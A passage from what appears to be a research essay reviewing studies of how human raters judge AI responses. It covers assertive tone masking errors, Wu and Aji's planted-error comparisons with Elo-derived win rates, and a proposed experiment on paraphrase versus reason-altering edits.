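| Be authoritative and assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers reported fewer errors as responses became more assertive, while the researchers found more. The researchers' percentages appear to come from only about 50 or 60 responses per row, so the true error rate may not have risen. But the crowd workers were right only if it fell, and the researchers' sample gives no sign of that.

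This is good evidence that a confident tone makes errors harder to notice, but the test didn't isolate tone. The models wrote new answers instead of rewording existing ones, so the facts changed too. When the question was how to make sloe gin, one model's assertive answer gave a recipe, while its cautious answer included a disclaimer about limited knowledge of sloe gin and described ordinary gin instead. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. The correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and overall quality has the same weakness, since an answer that avoids the question sounds less assertive and is also less useful.

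In another experiment, Hosking and colleagues showed people two responses from the same model, one of which the model had written for a different prompt. People rightly marked the mismatched responses as irrelevant, but they also found more factual errors and self-contradictions in them than in the matching ones. Neither fault depends on the prompt, so both sets should have had about the same number of each. Once people dislike a response, they seem to find other faults with it. A tester therefore shouldn't rely on people's explanations of why they disapprove.

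A tester who plants errors in answers knows in advance which ones are flawed. For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways. Some answers were correct, while others contained factual errors or imitated the spelling or grammar of someone learning English. Each kind came in two lengths, about 100 words and about 50. They then read all the answers and revised any that lacked the intended errors.

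They recruited 377 crowd workers for 5,280 comparisons and 20 people with postgraduate degrees for a sample of 200. Wu and Aji turned the choices into *Elo ratings*, the system used to rank chess players. If two answers have ratings A and B, the expected win rate of the first is:

> 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A) / 400))

Applied to the published ratings, this formula estimates how often each group would choose the correct 100-word answer over a weaker one, with ties counting as half.

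| Weaker answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minor factual error | 52% | 54% | 60% |
| Several major factual errors | 59% | 83% | 97% |
| Grammatical mistakes | 61% | 58% | 98% |
| No errors, but half the length | 67% | 68% | 90% |

Crowd workers penalised a short correct answer more than a long one with several major errors. Some of those errors were absurd, such as a recommendation to drink ten cups of coffee a day in an answer about stress. The experts reacted much more strongly to major errors, but a single minor error hardly affected either group's ratings. The experts' results are less precise because each kind of answer appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons.

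The answers differed in more ways than the planted fault. The version with grammatical mistakes gave somewhat different advice about stress, and halving an answer removes useful content. Wu and Aji also didn't include a faithful paraphrase of the correct answer, so the crowd workers' weak reaction to errors can't be compared with their reaction to harmless rewording. When Wu and Aji asked for separate judgements of accuracy, helpfulness and language, GPT-4's evaluations improved significantly but the crowd workers' did not.

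### Giving people both edits

None of these studies gave people both faithful paraphrases and reason-altering edits of the same AI responses, so they can't show whether people respond more to reasons than to wording. Bharadwaj and colleagues did collect human choices, but their pairs varied chosen features such as length and jargon. Other researchers may have run the full test.

Such a test would be affordable. A tester could prepare 450 responses and have 100 people each rate 45 of them, then return a week later. In the second session, each person would see 15 of their responses unchanged, 15 as paraphrases and 15 with one reason altered, in random order. The tester would randomly choose which responses to edit, and how, separately for each person, so that the easier responses didn't all receive the same kind of edit. Each person would see at most two versions of any response, with the same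 one-week gap for all three kinds.

At the rate Hosking and colleagues paid, the 9,000 ratings would cost about £1,350. In Ghafouri and colleagues' closely matched pairs, the size of the differences had a standard deviation of about 22 points. If changes in this test varied as much, the 95% interval for framing sensitivity would extend about 1.6 points either side of the estimate, or somewhat more after allowing for differences between people and between responses. Some participants wouldn't return for the second session. If the careless ones were the most likely to drop out, the results would overstate how consistent people are.
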